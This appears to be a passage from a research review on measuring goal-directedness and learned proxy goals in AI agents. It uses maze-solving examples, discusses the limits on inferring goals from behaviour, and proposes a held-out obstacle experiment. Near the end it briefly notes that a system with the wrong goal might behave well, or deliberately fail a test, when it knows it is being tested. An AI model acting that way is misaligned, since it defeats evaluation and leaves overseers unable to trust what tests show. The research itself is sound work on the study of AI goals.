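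Researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025, all since superseded. All eight measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In another task, each building action had a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one. No model did this task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to the best result their abilities allowed, so their remaining errors came mostly from limited ability.

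Everitt and colleagues measured only how agents pursue goals stated in the prompt, but their formula could also apply to a learned proxy. In an invented example, a mouse reaches the corner in 60 per cent of mazes with pockets when the cheese is also in the corner, and in 45 per cent when the cheese is elsewhere. If random moves succeed 5 per cent of the time, the mouse's score for the corner is (45 − 5)/(60 − 5), or about 0.73. Its failures would then come mostly from pockets that it can't get out of and only partly from a weaker tendency to head for the corner.

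### Limits on inferring a goal from behaviour

Bellot and colleagues proved limits on what an observer can predict from a system's past behaviour, even if the system always acts on a consistent view of the world. In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure, and it knows the true effect of each treatment on its usual patients. The hospital then wants to use it for patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. They constructed two internal models that agree on everything observed so far but lead to different treatments for the new patients, so an observer of the AI's earlier work could not tell which model it was using.

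An observer can rule out a decision only if some other decision looks better to the AI under every internal model that fits the past data. This is easier when the new setting was already common in training, and when the observer has seen the AI in several environments. If the observer and the AI know that something has changed but not what, the observer can't rule out any decision.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* objects that these results take the AI's goal as given, although an agent may have learned a proxy goal that matched the intended one only in training. Bellot and colleagues partly address this objection. An observer can still draw some conclusions about new decisions from past behaviour if the proxy and the intended goal usually agree, though weaker ones, but can draw none if nothing links the two goals.

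These limits apply equally to rules. A mouse that compares routes and a mouse that only recognises dead ends could make the same moves in every training maze without loops, so an observer who has seen only those mazes can't tell which description is right. But the limits concern predictions made without further tests. Arghal and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an experimenter who designs the environments can in principle identify an agent's goal, provided the agent sees everything, acts optimally and adapts perfectly to new environments. The mouse sees the whole maze but doesn't meet the other two conditions, so experiments can narrow down its goal without proving what it is.

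Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measure describes how well a chosen model fits a system. In one example, a mouse is in a maze without cheese, so no path is better than another for reaching cheese, and wandering looks the same as searching. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and every path leads to it. They also ask how anyone could tell whether a mouse wants a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry.

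Experimenters can easily avoid the first two examples by using only layouts where some paths reach the target and others don't. Identifying the mouse's exact goal is harder, and MacDermott and colleagues met a version of this problem. When they used their measure to search for the best-fitting goal, the result was narrower than the goal the reward described, because the agent always went to the nearest rewarded squares. In a detour test, however, the experimenter needs to distinguish "the corner" from "any square near the corner" only if the two goals predict different paths.

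Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tested whether a classifier could tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is evidence against reading goals from raw weights, since different networks can do the same task with very different weights. It is weaker evidence against the methods that found the cheese's location in the mouse's network and the compass in the taxi model, because those methods examined the activity of a single network on known inputs.

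They also accept part of the usual reply, that measures of goals can be useful in practice even if the concept is vague. They ask researchers to state the assumptions behind a measure and use it only where those assumptions hold. The held-out comparison fits that request because it only tests which of several stated models predicts better in a stated set of mazes.

More capable systems raise a different problem. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with the wrong goal might behave well, or deliberately fail a test, when that serves its goal. The mouse has no memory and no information that it is being tested, but experimenters can't assume the same of current language models.

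### A comparison with held-out obstacles

A test of the two views could start from the maze already described, with one loop and the cheese off both routes to the corner. It also needs obstacles where the goal model and the best available rules predict different paths. The choice of rules matters most. A network trained on mazes without loops could learn to ignore every branch that ends in a dead end, which would leave a single corridor to the corner and let it solve every such maze without comparing route lengths. It is much easier for the goal model to predict better than a simpler rule, such as "go up or right when possible".

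The table shows what four descriptions predict when the proxy is the top right corner, the cheese is elsewhere and the agent sees the whole maze.

| Obstacle | Shortest open route to the corner | Up or right when possible | Up or right, then follow the wall | Ignore dead ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed passage beside another opening up or right | Gets round | Gets round | Gets round | Gets round |
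| Pocket in the way | Avoids it, takes the shorter way round | Stuck inside | Enters, then follows the wall out | Avoids it, takes either way round |
| Pocket whose nearest edge leads to the longer way round | Takes the shorter way round | Stuck inside | Enters, then takes the longer way | Avoids it, takes either way round |

All of the descriptions predict the same moves around the first obstacle. The pockets eliminate the simplest rule, and varying which side is shorter separates the goal model from the other two. The test should also include a learned model for comparison, such as a small network trained to imitate the agent's moves from only the nearby cells, in case the agent follows a rule nobody has thought of.

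The goal model needs one adjustable number, how strongly the agent prefers shorter routes, which the experimenter can fit on unaltered mazes, as MacDermott and colleagues do. Testing the agent on mazes with the same pockets and the cheese in the corner would show whether it can solve such mazes at all. The experimenter should score every model on several agents trained from different seeds, since the seed can change which proxy an agent learns.

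This experiment would need little compute. Langosco and colleagues needed about 30 hours on one graphics processor for each training run, and the grid mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues already contain loops and produce agents that pursue a corner. If the agents took the shorter way round the pockets far more often than the dead-end rule predicts, describing them as having a goal would have predicted something that the best rule missed. If they took both ways equally often, the rule would be the better description, although the agents would still reach the wrong corner. If they got stuck in pockets that they can escape when the cheese is in the corner, neither description would be adequate, and their tendency to head for the corner would be weaker than their ordinary performance suggests.
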